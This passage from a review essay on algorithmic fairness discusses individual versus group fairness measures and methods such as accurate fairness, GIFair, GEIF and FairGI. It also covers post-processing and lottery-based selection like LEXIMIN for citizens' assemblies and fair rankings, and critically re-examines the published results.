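Another way to avoid arguing over the metric is to compare everyone with the truth. Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, consider each person together with a set of imaginary counterparts, who are identical except for their protected attributes. If y is the person's true outcome and f(x′) is the prediction for a counterpart x′, accurate fairness requires

D(y, f(x′)) ≤ K × d(x, x′)

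A person's distance from themselves is zero, so the prediction for them must be exactly right. The predictions for their counterparts must be close to that person's true outcome, y. The Lipschitz condition therefore holds between each person and their counterparts. A stricter version, accurate parity, requires the predictions for the person and every counterpart to equal y.

Li, Wu and Su prove that accurate parity implies statistical parity and equal error rates, but only in a population that includes the counterparts, each with the same true outcome as the original person. In the example of the ten applicants, the cutoff of 65 satisfies accurate parity because it makes no mistakes and ignores group membership. If we add each applicant's counterpart to the other group, A and B contain the same ten scores, and the rule accepts 50% of each. Among the real applicants alone, it still accepts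 60% of A and 40% of B.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. They trained neural networks on each person together with their counterparts, using the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Trained for accurate fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Same prediction for all counterparts | 93.3% | 98.6% |
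| Correct, and the same for all counterparts | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Gap in acceptance rates, real people only | 10.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap in acceptance rates, counterparts included | 4.5 points | 0.3 points |

Individual consistency improved with no loss of accuracy, but the gap between real groups rose slightly, by an amount well within the variation between runs. The paper's headline accuracy gains of 8% to 14% are relative to other methods of reducing bias, some of which had made the models much worse. One of those methods, SenSeI, was slightly more consistent (99.4%) but less accurate (85.1%).

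Li, Wu and Su also trained models on 68,191 hotel bookings from the travel company Ctrip to predict which room service a customer would receive, treating customers' spending and booking habits as protected. The share of customers whose prediction did not depend on these habits rose from 44% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.8%.

The larger difficulty is that "the truth" here means the recorded outcome. Li, Wu and Su acknowledge that historical practices may have biased this record in favour of privileged groups, but their definition still takes it as the target. Suppose two people differ only in their group and behave identically, but uneven policing has left only the person from A with a recorded offence. Accurate parity is then impossible, because it would require each person to receive both predictions, 1 and 0. The looser version can hold only if K × d is at least 1, which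 permits any difference in treatment between them.

Biased records do not always produce contradictions like this, and when they don't, a model can meet the requirement perfectly and still do harm. If managers gave poor ratings to everyone who had taken a career break, and most of those people were women, accurate fairness would require a model to reproduce the poor ratings for both the women and the men who had taken breaks. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges a similar limit for its correction method, which can remedy biased measurements only if the recorded outcomes are close to the truth.

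In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a decision matches one person's true outcome is not a question of fairness. They describe a student who is rejected by one university and later graduates with distinction from another. This shows that the first university made a mistake. To show that it was unfair, the student would need a comparison, such as a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

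On their account, evidence about a few people is enough to prove unfairness to individuals, whereas proving unfairness to a group requires information about the whole group. This difference remains even if Binns is right that both kinds of measure can express the same principles.

### Can similar treatment define fairness?

Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. In one of his cases, the makers of a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar defendants still get similar scores, but all of them could fairly complain.

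Ben-David and colleagues would presumably call this a wrong other than unfairness, since nobody does worse than anyone else. Fleisher rejects that reply. He says that, on many accounts, treating people fairly means treating them in a way one can justify to them, and nobody can justify the increase to these defendants. The dispute is partly about the word "fair", but under either definition a court that used the system would be doing something wrong that a consistency check would not reveal.

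Fleisher's next objection starts from Binns's point that a metric needs prior moral judgements. Fleisher compares two universities that use race in admissions. The first prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The second adds points for Black applicants because the test may be biased and they have had less access to preparation, so it treats a Black applicant who scores 1250 as similar to a white applicant who scores 1400. Each university can construct a metric under which it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Distinguishing between them requires a moral judgement about the use of race, so individual fairness cannot serve as the definition of fairness.

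Binns takes this fact to mean that an individual measure can include concerns about social injustice, while Fleisher takes it to mean that the measure gives no guidance until someone has decided what is fair. Ben-David and colleagues similarly say that the Lipschitz condition "outsources" the problem of defining fairness to the search for a metric.

Fleisher recommends using individual and group measures together as standard practice, partly because people who help set a metric may have biases they do not notice. Those biases do not cancel out when many people share them, but they may show up in group statistics. He cites Binns in support, although Binns argued that once an institution has settled its assumptions, it can usually use either kind of measure. Fleisher's advice seems safer, because a gap in acceptance rates can be a sign that the metric is wrong.

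### When people agree on the facts

Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that the incompatibilities are not only technical but "reflect deeper normative tensions" about which aspects of fairness should come first. The formal results they cite cannot establish that the tensions are normative, because those results take the metric as given. A better test is whether a conflict remains once everyone agrees on the facts.

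Suppose everyone agrees that bad schools have left group A less well prepared, that its members are not to blame, and that the test measures present preparation accurately. An applicant from A who scores 1500 is then as ready for college as an applicant from B who scores 1500, but the applicant from A would have scored 1600 with equal schooling. Friedler and colleagues describe colleges with three different aims: to select for achievement at the time of admission, to select for potential at birth, or to equalise social classes. A college with the first aim would compare raw scores, while colleges with the other two would adjust them, and no further data could show which college was right.

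If the last place goes to the applicant from A, the applicant from B with 1550 loses it despite being better prepared and having done nothing wrong. If it goes to the applicant from B, the one from A suffers again for having gone to a bad school. Both have a serious claim to the place. Binns accepts that a college may want both to admit students who are likely to succeed and to avoid penalising people for their circumstances. A panel with both aims still has to weigh them against each other, even when its members agree about every cause.

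Fleisher doubts that a metric can always express such a judgement. In his example, a committee cannot choose between two applicants with the same grades and test scores, Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee, reasonably, still cannot choose. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, Claire must be as far from the ideal as Bridget both before and after the retake. But her higher score must also bring her closer to the ideal than she was before, which is a contradiction.

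The argument shows that no single number can represent the committee's preferences. It is a weaker objection to individual fairness, which needs distances between people rather than a ranking. The committee could place Bridget and Claire some way apart, place Claire's two applications very close together, and give all three applications the same chance of admission.

Binns is right that these conflicts do not set individuals against groups, since the applicants from A and B each have an individual claim. But they are still conflicts of principle, and adjusting the metric can hide them. A panel that wants both to reward present preparation and to compensate for lost opportunity might compromise by adding 50 points to A's scores instead of 100. Someone who saw only the metric could mistake this moral compromise for an estimate of how far the test understates A's ability.

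## How are prediction models built to meet both requirements, and how well do they do?

Engineers who build models for both requirements rarely ask which inequalities a similarity metric should correct. They usually take the recorded features, leave out the protected attribute, and count two people as similar if their remaining features are close. For example, Liu and Wong (2024), in *Adversarial Learning of Group and Individual Fair Representations*, use the straight-line distance between people's features. A model that is fair by such a metric treats people with similar records similarly, so it repeats any injustice in those records.

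### The consistency score

The Lipschitz condition covers every pair of people, which makes it awkward to test. Many researchers instead use the consistency score, which goes back to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) and their paper *Learning Fair Representations*. For each person x, the tester finds the k most similar people, often ten, and compares their decisions with the one for x:

consistency = 1 − average of |Ŷ(x) − Ŷ(x′)|

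The average covers every person x and each of their k neighbours x′. A score of 79% means about two of a person's ten nearest neighbours, on average, get a different decision from that person.

Wu and colleagues describe a variant that compares each person with the average of their neighbours. The two versions give the same number for yes-or-no decisions but may differ for probabilities. For example, if a person has a 50% chance, half the neighbours have 0% and the other half have 100%, the variant gives a consistency of 100%, while the formula above gives 50%.

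The score and the Lipschitz condition can also give different results, as the ten applicants show. In this table k is 1, so the score compares each applicant's decision only with that of the most similar applicant.

| Rule | Consistency | Gap in acceptance rates | Lipschitz condition with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 75 | 100% | 20 points | Broken |
| Top two of each group | 80% | 0 | Broken |
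| Lottery for four places | 47% on average | 0 on average | Met |
| Accept everyone | 100% | 0 | Met |

The cutoff gets a perfect score because nobody's nearest neighbour is on the other side of it. The lottery gets a low score because the score is based on final decisions, whereas the Lipschitz condition applies to the probabilities of those decisions.

The last row matters most for interpreting the experiments, because a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone can also be fairly accurate when most people in the dataset have the same label. In German Credit, which labels 1,000 bank clients as good or bad risks, 70% are good risks. In Adult, 75% of people earn $50,000 or less. A fair model is useful only if its accuracy is clearly above 70% on German Credit and 75% on Adult, and several published models do not meet this standard.

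### Learned representations

Zemel and colleagues replaced each person's features with a new description, called a representation, and trained the predictor on that. Their method describes people by how well they match a few typical profiles, or prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three parts:

a × prediction error + b × difference between the groups' descriptions + c × distance between the descriptions and the original data

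The second part promotes group fairness, because a predictor given similar descriptions of both groups will accept similar shares of each. The third part promotes individual fairness, because people who start out alike should still have similar descriptions.

Liu and Wong object that the third part works only indirectly, because keeping descriptions close to the original data doesn't stop a predictor from placing its cutoff between two very similar people. They object similarly to DualFair, a 2023 method by Han, Lee and colleagues, which penalises treating a person differently from an artificial twin who differs only in the protected attribute. That penalty doesn't protect two real people who are merely similar from being treated differently.

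Their own method, GIFair, trains four small models together. An encoder produces the representation, and a classifier predicts the outcome from it. The other two are adversaries, which look for unfairness that the representation still allows. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The group adversary learns to label people 0 or 1 so that the share of 1s differs as much as possible between the groups.
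2. The individual adversary learns to give different labels to people whose original features are similar.
3. The encoder and classifier learn to predict well while making both adversaries fail.

Liu and Wong proved that the performance of the best possible adversaries limits how unfair any classifier that uses the representation can be. If the best group adversary can produce a gap of only 5 percentage points, no classifier can have a larger gap in acceptance rates. If the best individual adversary can separate only 10% of neighbouring pairs, every classifier has a consistency of at least 90%. But training finds a good adversary, not necessarily the best one, so the proof doesn't guarantee the fairness of a particular trained model.

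The three losses also differ in size, and the smallest, the individual loss, tends to have little influence on training. A second version, GIFair-focal, multiplies each loss L by (1 − L)^γ to bring them closer in size. With γ = 1, losses of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.25 and 0.09, so the larger is less than three times the smaller instead of five times.

Liu and Wong compared GIFair and GIFair-focal with an ordinary classifier, a method for group fairness only, a method for individual fairness only (iFair), Zemel's method and DualFair on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. On German Credit, at an accuracy of about 76%, the gap in acceptance rates was at least 3 percentage points for the best competing method, 2 for GIFair and 1 for GIFair-focal. At the same accuracy, consistency was 77.2% for the best competing method and 79.2% for GIFair-focal. iFair reached about 79% consistency, but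 its accuracy fell below 74%.

These differences are small. The test set has 300 people, and about 81 of them belong to the smaller group, so a single decision changes that group's acceptance rate by 1.2 percentage points. Each figure averages five training runs, which makes it more reliable. But a "67% improvement" in group fairness here is a drop from 3 points to 1. A bank that approved everyone would be only about six points less accurate than GIFair, and it would score perfectly on both kinds of fairness.

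### Penalties during training

Nine of the sixteen works that Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed change how the model is trained, mostly by using the weighted sum of penalties described earlier. The penalties differ considerably between works.

*Individual Fairness with Group Constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Ulloa and colleagues, 2024) presents GEIF, a method for networks of people in which links stand for friendships or for similar financial or criminal records. A graph neural network predicts something about each person from their features and those of the people linked to them. GEIF compares rankings instead of using the Lipschitz constant, which Wang and colleagues consider hard to choose.

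GEIF ranks the people most similar to each reference person twice, first by input features and then by the model's outputs. If Anna is closest to Ben on the first list but third on the second, the model's outputs place two other people closer to Ben than Anna. Higher positions count for more because the method divides each person's similarity by log₂(position + 1), so a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.9 in first place and 0.57 in second. Individual fairness is the average agreement between the two lists, where 1 means perfect agreement.

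The group penalty then compares this agreement between groups. GEIF divides the lower group's average by the higher group's, so a value of 1 means the model preserves similarities equally well for both. The method adds both penalties to the prediction error.

The table compares an ordinary graph network, GEIF with only the individual penalty, and the full method, in that order. The tasks are to predict social circles on Facebook, credit risk in Germany, card payments (Credit) and suitability for bail.

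| Dataset | Accuracy | Ranking agreement | Ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78%, 80%, 79% | 0.36, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.33, 0.26, 0.67 |
| German | 66%, 65%, 66% | 0.42, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.61 |
| Credit | 61%, 69%, 69% | 0.37, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.32, 0.27, 0.63 |
| Bail | 82%, 80%, 81% | 0.34, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.37, 0.28, 0.65 |

The individual penalty alone raised the agreement by about 70% on the German data and roughly doubled it on the other three datasets. But the benefit went mostly to one group, so the ratio got worse on every dataset. Adding the group penalty more than doubled the ratio on three datasets and nearly doubled it on the fourth, and lowered the agreement by only 0.02.

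This is not a trade between individual fairness and statistical parity. A model could accept 80% of men and 20% of women and still have a ratio of 1 if it preserved similarities equally well, or equally badly, for both. Wang, Ulloa and colleagues didn't measure acceptance rates, because they think the usual measures ignore how the two kinds of fairness interact. GEIF did well on the two measures it was designed to improve, but its effect on the usual ones is therefore unknown. The German results are also weak in absolute terms. All seven models in that comparison were between 62% and 68% accurate, while calling everyone in the full dataset a good risk would be 70% accurate.

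A companion method handles people whose outcome nobody knows yet. In the version of COMPAS that Wang, Dzuong and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Fairness with Group Awareness Under Uncertainty*, used, this applies to 7,558 of 10,325 defendants. Many fairness methods drop such people or treat their outcome as settled, and either choice can distort who seems similar to whom. The new method, fairCox, builds on the Cox model, a standard tool in medical statistics that estimates how a person's features raise or lower the risk of an event over time. It adds penalties of the same two kinds as GEIF. (As printed, the formula adds fairness scores to a loss, and minimising that would make the model less fair, so the training presumably subtracts them.)

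On COMPAS, the ordinary Cox model had a ranking agreement of 73.5% and a ratio between groups of 59.7%. These rose to 80.6% and 63.5% with only the individual penalty, and were 77.7% and 74.9% with both penalties. Across four datasets, adding the group penalty lowered agreement by 2.0 to 4.2 points and raised the ratio by 11 to 16 points.

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of pairs of people that the model put in the right order, using only pairs where it is known who had the event first. On COMPAS, fairCox got 71.5% of pairs right, compared with 69.2% for the ordinary Cox model and 75.2% for a neural network with no fairness penalty. On the other three datasets, it scored between 0.6 and 3.0 points below that network.

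### A test that includes acceptance rates

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, also work with graph networks, but they report the gap in acceptance rates alongside an individual measure. Their method, FairGI, uses the within-group form of individual fairness, which never compares people from different groups. Its loss has three parts:

- the prediction error
- a group part, in which an adversary tries to guess people's group from the network's internal description of them, first among everyone and then among the qualified alone
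- an individual part, which penalises different outputs for similar people in the same group and adds a further penalty when a group's total exceeds a set limit

The researchers tested it on a social network (Pokec-n), basketball players (NBA) and credit-card clients (Credit). Each cell lists the results for the three datasets in that order, and lower is better in the last two columns. The individual fairness measure here covers the whole population, including pairs from different groups.

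| Method | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates (points) | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.8%, 69.1%, 70.4% | 2.2, 17.1, 14.6 | 900, 17.9, 39.1 |
| FairGNN, for group fairness | 69.9%, 73.0%, 73.4% | 0.9, 1.2, 3.9 | 192, 18.5, 13.8 |
| GUIDE, mainly for individual fairness | 69.5%, 63.3%, 62.0% | 3.0, 13.9, 13.9 | 102, 19.8, 1.9 |
| FairGI, for both | 68.9%, 73.1%, 74.1% | 0.6, 0.4, 3.8 | 67, 0.08, 1.8 |

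FairGI did best on both kinds of fairness without losing accuracy. When the researchers removed its individual penalty on the Credit data, the group gaps grew as well, so the penalty improved both kinds of fairness there. FairGNN, which has no individual penalty, still cut individual unfairness sharply on two of the three datasets. GUIDE cut individual unfairness by 95% on Credit but barely changed the group gap.

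The individual measure has a serious weakness. It adds up the squared differences between similar people's outputs, so it depends on the scale of the outputs. Suppose a network accepts everyone whose output is above zero. Dividing every output by 15 would cut the measure by a factor of 225 without changing any decisions. FairGI's most striking result, the fall from 17.9 to 0.08 on the NBA data, is a reduction of about that size. Some of it may reflect more consistent decisions, but we can't tell from the measure how much. Shrinking outputs would also explain why a penalty that applies only within groups improved the score for the whole population. Zhan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people in different groups may vary so much that comparisons between them matter little.

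### Searching for the Pareto frontier

A weighted sum guarantees neither requirement, and as *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) explains, it can also miss parts of the Pareto frontier whatever weights the developer tries. Suppose there are three candidate models. P has no group unfairness and an individual unfairness of 10, R has the reverse, and Q has 6 of each. None beats another on both counts, so all three are on the frontier. With equal weights of one half, P and R each total 5 and Q totals 6. If the weights shift either way, P or R drops below 5, but Q stays at 6. The weighted sum therefore never picks Q, although Q may be the compromise that people want.

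Multi-objective search avoids this by keeping the aims separate. One common algorithm, NSGA-II, starts with a population of candidate models, keeps those that no other candidate beats on every aim, and combines and alters them to create new candidates. In *Optimizing fairness and accuracy*, Nagpal, Shahsavarifar and colleagues (2024) use the Adult and German Credit datasets to test a related "minimax" approach, which tries to make the worst result as good as possible. They conclude that a model can account for several fairness aims at once.

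*A Multi-Objective Framework for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (Nagpal, Khan and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, compares several search algorithms on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Its group loss is the gap in acceptance rates. Its individual loss measures how much predictions change when only the protected attribute changes. Nagpal and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, but it is closer to Bian's discriminative risk than to Kusner and colleagues' causal definition, in which other features would change too.

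The paper's headline result is an accuracy of 94.29% on German Credit, against 82% for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, but the higher figure covers only the cases the technique accepted. It set the others aside as "rejected", and its accuracy on those was 75.38%. The test set was a fifth of 1,000 clients, or 200, and the two percentages fit 66 correct out of 70 accepted cases and 98 correct out of 130 rejected ones. That makes 164 correct out of 200, or 82%, the same as XGBoost alone. So the technique separated out the harder cases without improving the predictions.

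The COMPAS results have a similar problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Individual loss | Group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 68.6% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Differential evolution | 65.6% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Setting cases aside: accepted | 71.4% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Setting cases aside: rejected | 64.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Nagpal, Khan and colleagues describe the individual loss of 0.41 as a significant reduction in individual unfairness, but it is the highest they report on any dataset. The result also shows that a model can come close to meeting the group requirement while falling well short of the individual one. The groups' acceptance rates differ by only one point, but if the loss counts yes-or-no predictions, 41% of these people would have received a different prediction with a different protected attribute.

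Differential evolution, another search algorithm, gives a much better result here. Both losses are low, and accuracy is only about one percentage point below XGBoost's 66.7%. This algorithm minimised a weighted sum, although the paper describes its approach as avoiding them. On Adult, it reached an individual loss of 0.01, but its accuracy of 75.05% is no better than predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. The paper gives no fairness losses for the unmodified models, so readers cannot tell how much any of the algorithms improved fairness.

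### Changing decisions after training

Post-processing suits an institution that can't retrain its model, for instance because it bought the model from someone else, but it is hard to choose which people should get a different decision.

Wu and colleagues describe a standard method called reject-option classification, which changes decisions in uncertain cases. For example, an institution might keep the decisions that the model makes with more than 60% confidence. Among the remaining cases, it accepts everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the other. This narrows the gap between groups, but two people with the same score in these uncertain cases get opposite decisions if they belong to different groups.

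*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019) starts instead with decisions that depend on the protected attribute. Suppose a lender accepts 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and would have accepted 12 of the 50 refused women if they had been men. To equalise the rates, the lender has to accept ten more women. If it chooses ten of those 12, only two decisions still depend on sex. If it chooses ten refused women at random, it will on average accept 2.4 of the 12 and 7.6 women it would have refused as men. Those 7.6 acceptances and the 9.6 remaining refusals depend on sex, about 17 decisions in total. Both choices achieve parity, but the first is far better for individual fairness.

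This works on its own only when enough refused people would have got a different answer. If only four of the women would have, the lender would have to find six more in some other way. Lohia and colleagues tested their method on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. Benítez-Peña and colleagues classify it as needing a lot of computation, despite steps to make it more efficient.

Equalised odds poses a different problem, because the usual correction relies on chance. Suppose the model accepts everyone in group A who scores 50 or more, and A's true and false positive rates are both higher than B's. The correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed might refuse a random 20% of the people it would have accepted in A. Someone who scores 95 would then have the same 80% chance of acceptance as someone who scores 51, while someone who scores 49 would have none.

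*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) replaces such jumps with continuous curves. In this example, the chance of acceptance might rise steadily from 0% at a score of 40 to 100% at 80. A two-point difference in score then changes a person's chance by 5 percentage points instead of up to 80. The institution still has to choose the curve so that the error rates match across groups. The method needs little computing and was tested on COMPAS and a credit-risk dataset. A smooth curve makes treatment more consistent within a group, but if B keeps its original cutoff, people in A and B with the same score can still have quite different chances.

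### What happens when a model pursues only one aim

The clearest evidence comes from Liu and Wong, who switched off parts of GIFair on the COMPAS data. With the group penalty off, the model predicted that 47% of African American defendants and 29% of other defendants would reoffend. With both penalties on, the figures were 40% and 38%.

They then switched off the individual penalty instead, and looked at pairs of defendants whose records differed only by one day in the time between screening and arrest. In 14 of these pairs, the two defendants got different predictions, which a one-day difference can't justify. With both penalties on, this happened in only one pair. Liu and Wong don't say how many such pairs there were in total, so we can't tell whether 14 is a large share.

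Similarly, in Zhou's thesis experiment on the Adult data, a parity correction reduced individual fairness more when the groups were further apart. But this harm isn't inevitable, since FairGNN, which enforces only group fairness, improved the individual measure on two datasets.

Group statistics can also hide arbitrary decisions, a problem that Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) study in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*. Two models may be equally accurate and equally fair to groups, yet disagree about the same person. In the example of the ten applicants, suppose that those who scored 70 or more would do well. Both models accept the 80 and the 70 from group B and the 90 from group A. For the last place, one model picks A's 80 and the other picks A's 70. Each model accepts 40% of each group and makes one mistake, rejecting a group A applicant who would do well. The two models therefore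 have the same error rates within each group, and no group measure can distinguish them. But which of the two applicants gets the last place depends on which model the institution happens to use.

That choice may depend on the random numbers used at the start of training. Long and colleagues reduce this arbitrariness by combining many models, so that no single training run decides a case. They report little loss of accuracy, but the institution has to train many models.

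### How far the tests reach

The individual fairness results in this section come from different measures. GIFair's 79% is the share of neighbours who got the same decision, GEIF's 0.71 compares rankings, and the 0.01 for differential evolution measures the effect of changing a protected attribute. A model that doesn't use the protected attribute as an input gets a perfect score on the last measure, even if it gives many similar people different decisions and so does badly on the first. Ranking these methods by individual fairness would require testing them all with the same measure.

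Many of the studies test their methods on the same three datasets. Of the sixteen works that Benítez-Peña and colleagues list, nine use Adult, nine use German Credit and eight use COMPAS. The survey says that each dataset appears in about 20% of the studies, but that figure seems to be each one's share of all dataset uses. Methods that do well on these three may be fitted to their quirks, and German Credit, with 1,000 people, is too small to detect modest improvements.

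Nine of the sixteen works (56%) have public code, and the other seven are harder for outsiders to check. Only the work on FairShap, a method that gives some training examples more weight than others, systematically compares fairness, accuracy and computing time. Its running times range from 0.03 seconds to about seven and a half minutes. The survey gives rough times for the others. GIFair takes 30 to 45 minutes on the Adult dataset and 45 to 60 on COMPAS, and DualFair can take several hours. These times are manageable for one small table of data, but they multiply when a developer has to retrain the model for every combination of weights.

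The survey, from February 2026, also finds that images and language are largely missing from this research. FairShap's tests include three collections of face photographs, but none of the sixteen works lists a text dataset. Their results therefore provide very little evidence about language models that screen job applications or summarise a borrower's file. For those models, even the first step, deciding whether two documents describe similar people, is much harder than measuring the distance between two rows of numbers.

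## Can lotteries meet group quotas and still treat individuals equally?

An institution with fewer places than suitable applicants has to accept some people and reject others who are similar, but it can still give them similar chances. Economists call a guarantee about chances before the draw "ex ante" and a guarantee about the final result "ex post". A lottery over outcomes that all meet the group requirement can guarantee fairness to groups ex post and make the odds as fair as possible to individuals ex ante.

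### Why a lottery can be fair

*Fairness* (Broome, 1991) bases its account of why lotteries are fair on people's claims. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her in particular, as a doctor owes treatment to a patient. Fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. But that would waste the medicine, and the good it does usually outweighs the unfairness of giving it to only one of them. A lottery is then second-best, because it gives the patients equal chances but not equal outcomes.

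In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller distinguishes this argument from the view that a 50% chance of the medicine is half a share of it. A lottery doesn't divide the medicine, since one patient gets all of it. On Piller's reading, Broome needs only the weaker idea that giving people chances is one of the ways we treat them, so equal chances satisfy fairness to some extent.

### What quotas do to the chances

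Suppose an organiser needs a panel of ten, with five members from each of two groups, and 80 people from group A and 20 from group B volunteer. Without quotas, everyone could have a 1/10 chance. With quotas, exactly five of A's 80 volunteers serve, so their chances add up to five and average 1/16. The lowest chance can't be above the average, so giving all 80 the same 1/16 chance is the best the organiser can do for the worst-off volunteer in A. By the same reasoning, everyone in B should get 5/20, or 1/4.

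Chances are now equal within each group, but a volunteer from B has four times the chance of an otherwise identical volunteer from A. Looser quotas narrow the difference. If the panel may have between four and six members from each group, the organiser can always take six from A and four from B, which makes the chances 7.5% for A and 20% for B.

Whether the difference is unfair depends partly on whether we measure people's chances from when they were invited or from when they volunteered. Suppose the organiser invited 1,000 people from each group, and 8% of those in A and 2% of those in B volunteered. When the invitations went out, the average chance of ending up on the panel was 5 in 1,000 in both groups, so the quotas offset B's lower response rate. But a volunteer from A can still object that an equally willing person from B has better odds only because other people in B were less willing.

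### Choosing citizens' assemblies

Real quotas cover several features at once, such as gender, age and education, and each person counts towards all of them. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) studied panels of randomly chosen people who meet to discuss a policy question. Organisers invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, tend to volunteer more often than others, so organisers set quotas that roughly match the population. A panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women.

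An earlier method, LEGACY, added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to cause trouble with the quotas later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues replaced it with LEXIMIN, which works out the odds before drawing anything:

1. Take a few panels that meet the quotas, and find the odds of drawing each one that give volunteers the fairest chances.
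2. Look for another valid panel that would improve those chances most, which usually means one with people whose chances are low, and add it to the list.
3. Repeat until no further panel would help, then draw one panel from the list using the final odds.

"Fairest" here means making the smallest chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. For three people, chances of 5%, 10% and 15% are fairer than 5%, 5% and 20%, because the smallest chance is the same in both but the second smallest is 10% instead of 5%.

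The list can be short even when there are very many valid panels. The panel of ten can be filled in about 373 billion valid ways, but a list of 16 panels is enough. The organiser can split A's volunteers into 16 teams of five and B's into four teams of five, then put each A team on one panel and each B team on four. Drawing one of the 16 panels with equal probability gives every volunteer exactly the right chance, which is 1 in 16 for A and 1 in 4 for B.

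Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on ten real pools from six organisations. The table shows five of these pools. The LEGACY figures are upper limits estimated from 10,000 simulated draws, and the LEXIMIN figures are exact.

| Organisation | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Smallest chance, LEGACY | Smallest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
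| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. The exception was the MASS LBP pool, where the quotas ruled out few panels. Under LEXIMIN, the least likely volunteer's chance was between 26% and 65% of the average. LEXIMIN helped many volunteers, since in the median pool 46% had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

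The people least likely to be chosen under LEGACY tended to have many features that were overrepresented among volunteers. A rough calculation by Flanigan and colleagues suggests that such people could not make up for their poor odds in the draw by volunteering more often. In the median pool, the smallest chance under LEGACY was less than a hundredth of the average, so these people would have to volunteer 100 times as often as the average person. That is impossible because typical response rates are between 2% and 5%.

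LEXIMIN makes individuals' chances of selection more equal, but it does not guarantee fair representation for combinations of features. In the one pool where the researchers checked, the two methods represented groups such as young women with about the same accuracy. Organisers who care about a combination still have to set a quota for it, and each extra quota may make individual chances less equal.

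By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels, and groups in the United States, Germany, Denmark and Belgium had also adopted it. The algorithm took between one second and 67 minutes on a laptop, although finding even one valid panel is computationally hard in general. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the odds into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the chosen panel's number live. Volunteers could check their own chance of selection by seeing how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

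### Rankings

A ranking distributes attention rather than places, and people near the top get most of it. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) sets lower and upper limits on how many members of each group may appear in the first position, the first two, the first three and so on. Every ranking the lottery can produce must respect these limits. The method chooses among such lotteries by applying LEXIMIN's standard to each person's expected gain or loss compared with a ranking by score alone.

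In their example, four men rank first, second, fourth and fifth by score, and four women rank third, sixth, seventh and eighth. At every point from the top three onwards, each gender must fill at least half of the places so far, rounded down. The top four can therefore include at most two men and the top six at most three, so the best places open to men are 1, 2, 5 and 7. These add up to 15, compared with 12 in the ranking by score, so the men must drop at least three places in total.

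In the best single ranking, one man loses two places, one loses one and the others lose none. A lottery over four valid rankings divides the loss equally. The columns identify the men by their score rank.

| Probability | First | Second | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3/16 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Average place | 1.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 |

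Each man loses 0.75 places on average, which is the smallest equal loss possible. (As printed in the paper, the second ranking has its last two people the wrong way round, which would raise the fifth man's average loss to 1.25.)

García-Soriano and Bonchi proved that their algorithm finds the exact best lottery in a time that grows manageably with the number of people. They tested a faster approximate version on the 1,000 highest-scoring men and the 1,000 highest-scoring women in an Indian engineering entrance exam, where only four women were in the top 100. When women had to fill roughly 30% of the top places, wherever the cutoff fell, the worst-off person lost 358 places in the best single ranking and an average of 186 under the lottery. A standard measure of ranking quality, which rewards placing high scorers near the top, fell by less than 1%. On law school data, where the scores of men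 and women were closer, the lottery reduced the worst loss from ten places to about five and a half.

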